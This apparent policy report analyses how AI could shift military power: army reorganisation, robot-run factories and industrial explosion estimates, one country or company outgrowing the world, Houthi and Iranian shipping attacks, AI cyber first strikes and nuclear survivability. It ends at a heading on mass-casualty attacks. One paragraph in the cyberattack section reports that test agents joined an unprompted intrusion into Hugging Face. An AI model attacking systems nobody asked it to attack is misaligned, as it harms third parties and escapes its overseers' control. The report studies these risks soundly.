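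Small, threatened states are likely to adopt AI quickly because they have fewer layers of approval and fewer officers whose careers depend on old equipment. Horowitz also expected wealthy countries with small populations to welcome machines that can replace scarce soldiers, and named Israel, Singapore and Australia among the countries well placed to use military AI.

Some countries fail to adapt even when they are in danger. Armenia faced a richer and better-armed Azerbaijan for years before losing to it in 2020. Ukraine and Israel attract attention partly because they adapted successfully, so studying only them exaggerates how much a threat helps a country adapt.

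Large powers have advantages that urgency can't replace. A system like Maven is worth much more to a force with satellites, secure networks and thousands of trained users. Spreading AI through supply, repair and personnel work also takes many engineers, as Ding and Dafoe argued from the case of electricity. A rich country can also withstand expensive mistakes. The United States lost time and money to Replicator's delays, but Ukraine could have lost a city through a similar failure. Large powers can learn from small ones, too. Ruzic quotes a British defence minister who, after watching Ukraine, wants to cut procurement times from six years to two.

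On balance, a country's ability to reorganise its armed forces does not closely follow its industrial size. Threatened states have the advantage when the weapon is cheap and simple, and large powers have it when AI has to connect many expensive systems. The ability to reorganise matters most in short wars. A slow great power may lose the first months of a long war and still have time to learn, as the United States did after 1941, while a country fighting a six-week regional war has to use whatever its soldiers already know.

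### Using AI to reorganise an army

More advanced AI might lower the organisational hurdle. Executives at Scale AI, an American company that sells AI to the Pentagon, expect groups of AI agents to monitor the battlefield, then plan, test and carry out complex operations, according to The Washington Times (2026). They have a commercial interest in saying so, but some of these capabilities already exist. The language models in Maven can suggest courses of action, and soldiers can use its tools to build simple software without writing code.

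AI agents could help with several of Steckler's eight barriers. They could draft contracts and security paperwork, run simulated battles to compare ways of organising a brigade, and write training courses for a new drone. In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making AI software work with each type of drone, a job coding agents could take over. Small armies might gain the most. If 20 people with AI can do the work of 2,000, a country that never had 2,000 trained targeting staff gains a new ability, while a large power mainly saves on salaries.

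Other barriers depend on people's decisions. An AI system could have identified in 2015 that the US Army was making a mistake by pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but junior officers already knew this and the Army did not act. Commanders also have to trust the system. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, an American warship captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Commanders should gradually come to trust better models, but only if someone tests the models and shows the results to the people whose lives depend on them. This is why Steckler wants the Pentagon to improve its testing instead of cutting it.

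Horowitz limited the theory's predictions about AI to systems built for a single task. In 2020, Horowitz wrote that a general AI that could write other algorithms and work in many fields would give whoever had it first a substantial advantage. Today's models are much closer to that description than the ones Horowitz was writing about, so the historical record of slow adoption is a less reliable guide than it was.

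An AI holder could also avoid reorganisation by building a new force around machines from the start. It would not have to persuade pilots or rewrite a promotion system, and if AI commanded most of the machines, it would need far fewer trained soldiers. This would lower the organisational barrier more for a newcomer than for an established army. The newcomer would still need to get the machines, and without many soldiers to fall back on, it would depend even more on factories and suppliers to replace its losses.

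## Factories run by robots and the lead they could give

A force made mostly of machines needs factories to replace its losses, and today those factories need workers. If robots could do every job in a factory, including making more robots, a country could build a large industry without a large population. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated how fast such an industry could grow. They call the paper a rough research note, but more detailed calculations have since given similar figures. The paper's publisher, the research organisation Forethought, has also examined whether the country that leads in AI could use this growth to leave its rivals behind.

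### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth to begin before robots can replace people. Factory workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to coach each worker, improve production lines and coordinate large projects. Coaching might double the average worker's output, better organisation might triple a firm's, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double the workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten.

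Coaching could help arms makers that lack skilled assemblers, because novices might soon do some of the assemblers' work. But the estimate of a tenfold gain is probably too high. The figure for organisation comes from the gap between average and top firms, and top firms often have better machines, which advice can't supply.

Once people can't work any faster, further growth depends on robots. Factories make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the whole network can reproduce itself, even if no single robot can. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment is designed for human bodies, but later factories could use whatever shapes work best.

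The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build larger structures. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually double in days or weeks. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objects that this may be too fast for factories powered by solar panels.

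They also extrapolate from the way costs fall as production rises. Experience in other industries suggests that the cost of a robot would halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and each halving would double the growth rate. About 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. If the number of robots grew that much, an initial doubling time of one year would shrink to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on middling ones. On the most optimistic assumptions it would fall below a second, which no factory could achieve. The extrapolation is therefore unreliable over so wide a range, and the speed of the first robot factories matters more for this report.

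### Why software would move first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate desk work before physical work. Companies already have enormous records of desk work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Software also avoids many physical problems, such as parts that jam or slip.

They expect industry to grow more slowly as well. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same. Software is also much easier to copy. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

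An AI holder could therefore have excellent AI models for years before robots greatly expanded its industry. Until then, the countries with the most factories would keep most of their advantage.

### How fast robot factories could double

Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of the initial *doubling time*, which is how long a stock, such as all robots or all factory equipment, takes to double. For both, they assumed today's machines, with plentiful AI to run them.

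One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If they could turn all of that value into new capital, they would match their existing stock in:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

New factories can start producing before the two years are over. If manufacturers continuously reinvest their output, capital grows at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and doubles in:

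ln 2 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years

The paper misprints trillions as billions and inverts the formulas for both of its estimates, but its conclusions follow from the correct ratios. Davidson and Hadshar start from two years and suggest that very capable AI managers could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night works three times as many hours, and if good AI control makes each hour twice as productive, its work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

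Five months is too short because new robots also need new factories. A manufacturer today might spread the cost of a plant over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double every T years, the plant has only T years to pay for itself, so the charge on each robot is 10/T times as large. Let s be the share of the robot's $100,000 cost that now pays for the plant. In thousands of dollars, robots then cover their own cost and that of their factories when:

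240T = 100(1 − s) + 100s × (10/T)

T is about 1.1 years if the plant accounts for a fifth of the cost, 1.6 years if it accounts for half, and about two years if it accounts for all of it. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range of one to two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price today.

They give more weight to the factory estimate, but they have limited confidence in either estimate, since the main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year and the appendix ends with "a few years".

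### What the simple estimates leave out

Both estimates omit costs that would slow growth:

- Equipment wears out. If manufacturers lost 8% of their capital each year, the growth rate in the factory estimate would fall from 0.48 to 0.40, and doubling would take 1.7 years instead of 1.4.
- Factories depend on mines, power stations and transport, which are not part of manufacturers' own capital.
- Ores become harder to extract as miners use up the best deposits.
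- Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.
- People will want to consume some of the output.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used more detailed data to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the essay, sets out the calculation. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate g, then:

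x = Ux + Wx + gCx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. U gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, W the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and C the buildings and equipment it must hold. All output goes into making other products, replacing old equipment or adding new capacity. Solving for g gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain with these production methods.

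The table converts the results into doubling times. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Cost included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Wear only, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
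| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These are short doubling times for an economy that uses no new production technology except automation. Consumption slows growth the most, and a government preparing for war could hold it down, as governments have done before.

The same data cast further doubt on a tenfold gain from coaching workers, because better workers would soon run short of machines. Even if every American plant ran all 168 hours of the week, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 0.61 to 1.38 a year.

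The first doubling would also take longer than the table shows, because the present economy makes the wrong mix of goods. For the fastest growth, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation begins, then two more to double again. A war in the first few years would therefore depend mostly on the industry that countries already had.

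Dollar totals can hide shortages of particular materials. Binder finds that higher mining costs barely affect growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. But a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals long before costs rose that high, but drone makers face a similar difficulty with dysprosium and terbium. The model also assumes a closed economy that has every industry it needs. A small country would have to import many of its machines and materials, and foreign suppliers could stop its growth by refusing to sell.

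### Whether the last human tasks would stop it

Economists disagree about how completely AI will automate production. Jones and Tonetti, who treat each task as a weak link, found in a preliminary version of their work that faster automation would leave output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise be. Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, even if people still did all the research. These results are compatible because only the first describes an economy where production still needs human labour.

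Binder partly answers the weak-link argument. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is persuasive for work that most people can learn quickly, but less so for aligning a missile seeker by hand, which a former accountant may need years of practice to do.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast an automated economy might grow but not when robots will be able to run one.

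### The robots that exist now

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Nearly three in five went to China. Most of the 2024 figures in this table were calculated backward from the federation's growth rates.

| Country | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change |
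|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | About 34,400 | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | About 44,700 | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | About 30,300 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | About 27,000 | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | About 9,100 | Almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States. Chinese companies made 55% of the robots China installed, and foreign firms supplied the rest. China also has much more work left to automate. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports 166 robots per 10,000 workers in China, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States also has more robots per worker than China.

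None of this growth is explosive yet. The world's stock of industrial robots rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and at that rate it would double in about eight years. Roughly a third of the robots installed that year replaced old ones. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026. Money is not the main obstacle. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) put the world market for robot installations at $16.7 billion, which is less than half the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

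Most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed. Humanoid robots could be more flexible, but manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 as of May 2025, by Davidson and Hadshar's count, and many of those were companion robots. Prices are falling. By August 2026 the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

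AI can now control robots well enough to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. To run a factory that reproduces itself, robots would have to do far more, including installing machine tools, finding faults and repairing one another without human help. But Binder argues that robots mainly lack a good enough controller. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery with similar machines, so mechanical arms can do skilled work with a competent controller. If that is right, better AI could make existing robot designs useful quite suddenly, although companies would still have to build them in large numbers.

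### How much a head start is worth

Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. More generally, if two countries start with equal industries, the leader produces 2^(L/D) times as much as the other, where L is its lead and D is the doubling time. If output takes 2.2 years to double, as in the table's estimate with consumption included, a two-year lead means only 1.9 times the production.

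Short leads in AI would matter little at these speeds. Even if output doubled every year, a lead of 93 days, which is how far the best open-weight model lags, would give a country only about 19% more production than its rival.

A country with a larger industry can make up for a late start. By the Defense Science Board's estimates, China's manufacturing output is at least 2.5 times America's, a gap that takes 1.3 doublings to close. To match China's output, the United States would need a lead of about 16 months if output doubled every year, or almost three years if it doubled every 2.2 years.

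If two countries' economies double in the same fixed time, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. A country that starts later falls behind by a fixed factor and then grows at the same rate. The leader can keep increasing that ratio only if its growth speeds up as its economy gets larger.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility. Davidson, who wrote the essay, asks whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If machines can do all the work, more output pays for more machines and more research, which may make later growth faster. A simple equation for this is:

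Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) its output at time t, and k a number that sets the speed. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its current size, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1:

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
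| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

At t = 50 the larger country's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe part of the process. Shortages of energy or materials would slow growth well before then.

The larger country wins here only because both have the same k. If the smaller one reinvests more or uses robots better, so that its k is 0.025, it catches up at t = 33.3, when both have an output of 6, and then pulls ahead. By this argument, the country with the larger product of k and starting size wins, even if it starts with the smaller economy.

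Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest formed a trading bloc, it would be larger than the United States and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

Davidson thinks an AI lead might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70% of world output. But Britain's rise took generations, so the comparison shows only that such a shift is possible. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. An alliance could therefore try to outgrow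 its rivals much sooner, though its members might worry that a smaller group would later do the same to them.

No country has every industry it needs. Making advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other foreign suppliers. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade cuts every country's output to a third. In that scenario, the United States would keep its share of world output and could accept the temporary loss to gain permanent dominance.

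The country might take too long to recover from the loss. Recovering from a threefold fall would take about 19 months if output doubled every year, and three and a half years if it doubled every 2.2 years. Its rivals would have good reason to attack or blockade it during that time. They might also lose a smaller share of their output, because they could keep trading with one another. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while everyone else lost half, each side would be left with 20% of the original world total. The essay sets military intervention aside, but a country that tried to outgrow all the others would have to expect it.

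### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while followers can study what it sells, publishes or fails to protect. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century partly by adopting foreign methods. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. Any country that buys a new robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

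To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks the United States would probably not do so on its own initiative, because its companies compete and many Americans would object to excluding other democracies. It would be more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their present controls on AI chips. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

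In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) had already given a reason to think copying might be too slow. He argued that at several points since the industrial revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. A lead of three years would be worth as much as 30 years were then if progress becomes 10 times faster, and so would a lead of about four months if it becomes 100 times faster. Spying and leaks would not speed up as much, because they depend on people and institutions. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb.

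The argument is strongest if only the leader has advanced AI. Human engineers might take a year to reverse-engineer a new robot, and by then it could be obsolete. But if followers have AI too, they can use it to speed up copying as well as invention. Followers would probably have capable AI, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best ones. This may not hold if leading laboratories keep much better models private, or if progress accelerates enough to make a few months decisive.

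The history Kokotajlo cites also suggests that factories are harder to keep secret than AI models. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. He argues that an AI project is much easier to guard than a whole economy. But an industrial explosion would involve much of the economy, including thousands of suppliers and customers. A leader might keep its best model secret for a year and still fail to hide the robots that the model designed.

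A single company would face similar difficulties and start with far less industry. Davidson considers a company that monopolises advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's within nine months. If it doubled once a year, this would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Davidson originally thought such rapid growth unlikely, but later found it more plausible if the company's AI had first improved far beyond human level. The company's government would also have to allow it to build an industry large enough to arm a great power.

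### Where the drones would be made

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the country that leads in superintelligence to win through production as well as technology. He imagines rapidly multiplying robot factories that make millions of missile interceptors and "billions of drones".

If output doubled every year, a maker starting at Ukraine's rate of about 6 million small attack drones a year would need between seven and eight years to reach a billion a year. Going from the 2026 rate of about 600 Patriot interceptors a year to a million would take nearly 11 years. A government could increase output faster at first by converting car plants and other civilian factories. Making a billion small drones would take roughly 270 TWh, equal to about 6% of the electricity the United States uses each year, so energy would not be a serious obstacle. The drones' 4 billion motors would be harder to supply.

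Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader in AI would also have the new factories. Davidson expects most of them to be outside the United States, even if it leads in AI, because that is where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI adds most value where it can direct existing machines and people. American companies would therefore compete to sell their models to manufacturers abroad. German manufacturers, for example, would use them to build robots in Germany. Those robots would build more robots nearby, so production would stay spread around the world.

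Location matters more for military power than for profit. An American company might own a factory in Germany and collect most of its earnings, but the German government could tax it, regulate it or take it over in a war. The United States could switch off the AI that ran the factory, though Germany might replace it with an open-weight model that would produce somewhat less. American leadership in AI could therefore increase the industrial strength of several middle-sized powers, including Japan and South Korea, which already install tens of thousands of robots a year. The United States could prevent this by refusing to sell, but it would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese companies.

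### Trailing in AI but leading in industry

China could benefit most if factories matter more than a small lead in AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries might lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry. China leads in manufacturing and electricity, and it builds more than half of the world's ships. Semafor considers it debatable whether the United States can ever catch up in batteries and electric cars, which use many of the same parts as robots.

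The Chinese government is also trying to bring AI into the country's factories. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robots central to industry and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Chinese factories already have about 2 million robots.

If China could also hold consumption down, its advantage would grow quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. In Davidson's equation, China would have both a larger initial industrial size and a higher k.

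American controls on chips could slow China, but perhaps not by much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that one server with eight advanced chips could do the thinking for about 130 full-time workers. At that rate, robots replacing 10 million workers would need about 77,000 servers. But the estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of about 10,000, so the chips could be a trivial expense or in severely short supply. Chinese robots also need software good enough to control them. If American laboratories developed such software several years before anyone else and kept it secret, China's larger industry might not make up for that lead.

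Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This seems to equate doubling output with 30 years of technological progress because economies have recently taken that long to double. But a country can produce more without having better technology. China already manufactures more than twice as much as the United States and is not 30 years ahead. To gain that kind of lead, it would have to use its greater output to support better research and weapons.

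The United States might also use space to offset a Chinese lead on the ground. In a November podcast on Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. That capacity could support space-based missile defences, or eventually give American industry first access to resources beyond Earth. But a rival could jam or hack the satellites, or attack the launch pads, which are at a few known sites.

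## Gaining military power without a large industrial base

Few AI holders will ever own robot factories on that scale. The rest could still get weapons from a country with a large industrial base, or use kinds of force that need much less industry, such as cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and attacks meant to kill many civilians.

### Weapons from other countries' factories

A country can import finished weapons, build foreign designs under licence or share production with an ally. Russia first imported the Shahed, a long-range Iranian attack drone, and then began making it at home. In a Modern War Institute essay, the US Army officers Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe write that Iran at first sent Russia 200 to 600 Shaheds a month. A factory at Alabuga in Russia can now make more than 5,000 a month.

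Alabuga produces the airframes and main components on site, so Iran could no longer halt production just by stopping shipments. Other suppliers could disrupt production more. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. It also reports that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to Alabuga. Revels and Uribe report that North Korea may also have supplied 40% of Russia's artillery shells.

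A small AI holder would struggle to do what Russia did. Russia already had engineers, explosives plants and a large arms industry when it got Iran's Shahed design, and it could put thousands of enterprises to work on military orders. A country without these could import Shaheds but would need much longer to start making them, and until then its supplier could cut it off.

Allies can also share production. In 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to co-produce 155 mm shells and GMLRS guided rockets, and Revels and Uribe want similar agreements for drones, mainly to shorten supply routes. More than 90% of American military supplies travel by sea, but the United States builds only 0.1% of the world's ships and China builds 53%. Rockets made in Australia would have less ocean to cross in a Pacific war.

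Co-production gives the smaller ally a plant and trained workers, but the ally still depends on others for components if the plant has to import its rocket motors. Revels and Uribe accept that relying on allies could also give those allies leverage over the United States, since an ally that wanted to stay out of a war could hold back deliveries.

Relying on another country's industry can be enough to pass the regional test, as Azerbaijan showed with Turkish drones, and also for denial. It could meet the great-power test only while another major industrial country kept supplying the weapons, so the war would depend on that country's factories and its willingness to continue.

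### How the Houthis and Iran disrupted shipping

The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that governs most of Yemen's population, are the clearest case of an armed group using another country's industry to fight a great power. In late 2023 they began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. They depended heavily on Iran for ballistic missile parts and targeting data.

By March 2025 the Houthis had attacked American warships 174 times and commercial vessels 145 times, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). About 60% of ships linked to the EU went around Africa to avoid the Red Sea, which added roughly $1 million in fuel costs per voyage. The White House published these figures to justify a bombing campaign, so it had reason to stress the harm, but shipping companies did abandon the Red Sea route in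 large numbers.

*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that over 15 months the US Navy fired 120 SM-2 interceptors at about $2 million each and 80 SM-6s at about $4 million each to defend ships. Those 200 missiles cost around $560 million, enough to buy 28,000 drones at $20,000 apiece. A single destroyer costs around $2 billion and carries hundreds of sailors, which makes the exchange less lopsided than those prices suggest. The harder problem for the Navy was replacing the interceptors, which it would also need in a war with China.

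From 15 March to 5 May 2025 the United States tried to end the Houthi threat to shipping by bombing. It carried out more than 1,100 strikes and lost at least seven Reaper drones, and some estimates put the cost near $2 billion. The campaign ended with a deal in which the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships, but they kept the ability to attack other countries' ships. Minor (2026), in *A Fresh Look at the Houthi Threat to Maritime Shipping*, judged that American and Israeli strikes had hurt the Houthis without eliminating that ability. By July 2026 the Houthis had not attacked a merchant ship since the previous year, but Red Sea traffic had still not recovered because the threat of attack kept ships away.

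That month they used it against Saudi Arabia, declaring an embargo on Saudi shipping on 20 July. On 23 July the Houthis said they had struck two Saudi tankers, and several others had already turned back or changed course (MarineLink, *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea*, 2026). Within a week of the declaration, traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, had fallen by 56%, according to Rahman's *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo* (2026). A complete closure of the strait would cut the global oil supply by 7%, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Announce Naval Blocked on Saudi Arabia* (2026).

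In late November the Houthis offered to lift their embargo on Saudi ports and airports if Saudi Arabia ended its blockade of Yemen's, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Yemen’s Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman*.

The Houthis arguably passed the denial test against the United States, which aimed for free navigation for everyone but settled for the safety of its own ships. However, the United States never sent ground troops, and it might have accepted much greater losses if more had been at stake.

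Iran could weaken the Houthis by withholding missile parts, targeting data and advisers, though this leverage has not given it full control over them. Minor thinks the Houthis stayed out of the first phase of the Iran war partly because they hoped to gain more from talks with Saudi Arabia. A capable AI model could make such a group somewhat more independent by helping it find and identify ships from public data, but it could not replace the missile parts.

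Iran has done something similar in the Strait of Hormuz with its own weapons. By late July, the war in the Gulf had cut oil shipments by about 10% of global supply, and 12 consecutive nights of American strikes had not reopened the strait. In September, Reuters' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows* (2026) reported seven ships passing through, compared with a ten-day average of 15, although the count may miss ships that switched off their transponders.

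Both cases depend on geography. Oil tankers are large and slow, their owners and insurers are easily frightened, and they have to pass close to a hostile coast. A landlocked actor with the same missiles and AI models could not threaten them in this way.

### A first strike by cyberattack

A cyberattack needs computers and expertise but no explosives or assembly lines, so it is the most direct way to turn a good AI model into force. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) warned the US Senate that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that its owner could launch "a splendid first cyber strike" and leave the enemy unable to hit back.

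Mitre meant retaliation by another cyberattack. A country that lost its cyber forces in this way could still fire missiles, send drones or cut off trade. To disarm it completely, the attacker would also have to disable weapons that crews can operate without outside networks.

Mitre asked senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that one server with eight advanced chips could do the cognitive work of about 130 workers. At that rate, a million programmers would need about 7,700 servers. The estimate is extremely uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a middle-sized state might be able to get and run that many servers, while most armed groups could not.

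Public evidence shows that AI can already carry out serious attacks. Kempkey and colleagues report that agents can find weaknesses in software and break into systems with very little human help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No one had told them to attack, so the case is good evidence that groups of agents can organise an intrusion by themselves. It is weaker evidence of what agents could do in a war, because a military keeps its most important systems on separate networks and expects enemies to attack them.

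Any lead may also be short-lived. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Mitre said in the same testimony that military history suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, which favours large, well-organised forces over a small AI holder with one excellent tool.

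The war in Ukraine gives further reason to doubt that cyberattacks alone can win a war. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries, but Ukraine kept fighting. Russia then bombed Ukrainian power stations for years, yet Ukraine's drone production still rose. A cyberattack that switches off a power station but leaves its turbines intact will usually do less lasting damage than a missile. Future AI could attack far more systems at once than Russia's hackers did, so the result could be much worse. But Ukraine's experience suggests that the damage would have to be very widespread or continue for a long time to make a determined country give in.

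Cyber weapons are also hard to use as threats. If an AI holder proves that it can shut down a rival's ports, the rival's engineers will look for the weakness and repair it, but if the holder keeps the method secret, the rival may not believe the threat. A state can test a nuclear weapon to prove that its bombs work without making them any less dangerous.

A cyberattack could therefore meet the denial test when the stronger power doesn't care much about winning. To meet the regional test, the attacker would also need weapons and an army ready to advance while the enemy's communications were down. In a long war against the United States or China, cyberattacks could slow the enemy's factories but could not supply the attacker's own forces.

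### What a nuclear arsenal can and cannot do

A state that already has nuclear weapons needs little conventional industry to deter conquest. It only has to convince an invader that some of its weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Losing even one large city would outweigh almost any gain, so the weaker state does not need to match its enemy in tanks, shells or drones. North Korea, for example, is poor, but an invader would risk losing a city.

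Starting a new nuclear arsenal is much harder, because it takes years of work at specialised plants that other countries can detect and attack. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. This option is therefore open mainly to states that built nuclear weapons long before they had advanced AI.

People disagree about whether advanced AI could make existing arsenals vulnerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that a large enough lead would overcome nuclear deterrents, while James Fearon thinks the defender would have too many ways to survive. Some simple arithmetic shows what is at issue. Suppose a state has N launchers and an attacker has the same probability p of destroying each one. Then:

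expected survivors = N(1 − p)

chance that at least one survives = 1 − p^N

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 50 launchers: expected survivors | 50 launchers: chance that any survive | 200 launchers: expected survivors | 200 launchers: chance that any survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 92% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.2 | 18% |

Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 50 survived. Missile defences would reduce the danger to the attacker without removing it. If ten missiles survived and the attacker had a 90% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one got through.

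Aschenbrenner's side can point out that AI might raise p by searching satellite images for mobile launchers, tracking submarines or finding weaknesses in command systems. Small arsenals would be in danger first. The formula also assumes that the attack on each launcher succeeds or fails independently. If an AI found a flaw in the command system that all 50 launchers shared, the attacker might disable them together, and the state would lose much of the protection of having many launchers.

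Fearon's objections also apply to p. Defenders can lower p by using AI to hide their launchers better, and the attacker can't measure p before a real war. The attacker's model might predict a success rate of 99.9%, but one wrong assumption about where the launchers are could leave many of them intact.

A belief that arsenals are vulnerable could be dangerous even if it is wrong. Kempkey and colleagues note that if AI seems to favour the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. A state that fears losing its weapons might use them early or give local commanders more freedom to launch.

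Nuclear weapons are much less useful in smaller disputes. The Houthis attacked American warships 174 times even though the United States has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. Neither attacker believed a limited attack would bring a nuclear response. An arsenal can therefore meet the denial test when a country's survival is at stake, but it can't defeat a neighbour in an ordinary war or replace the shells and drones that a long war uses up.

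### Mass-casualty attacks

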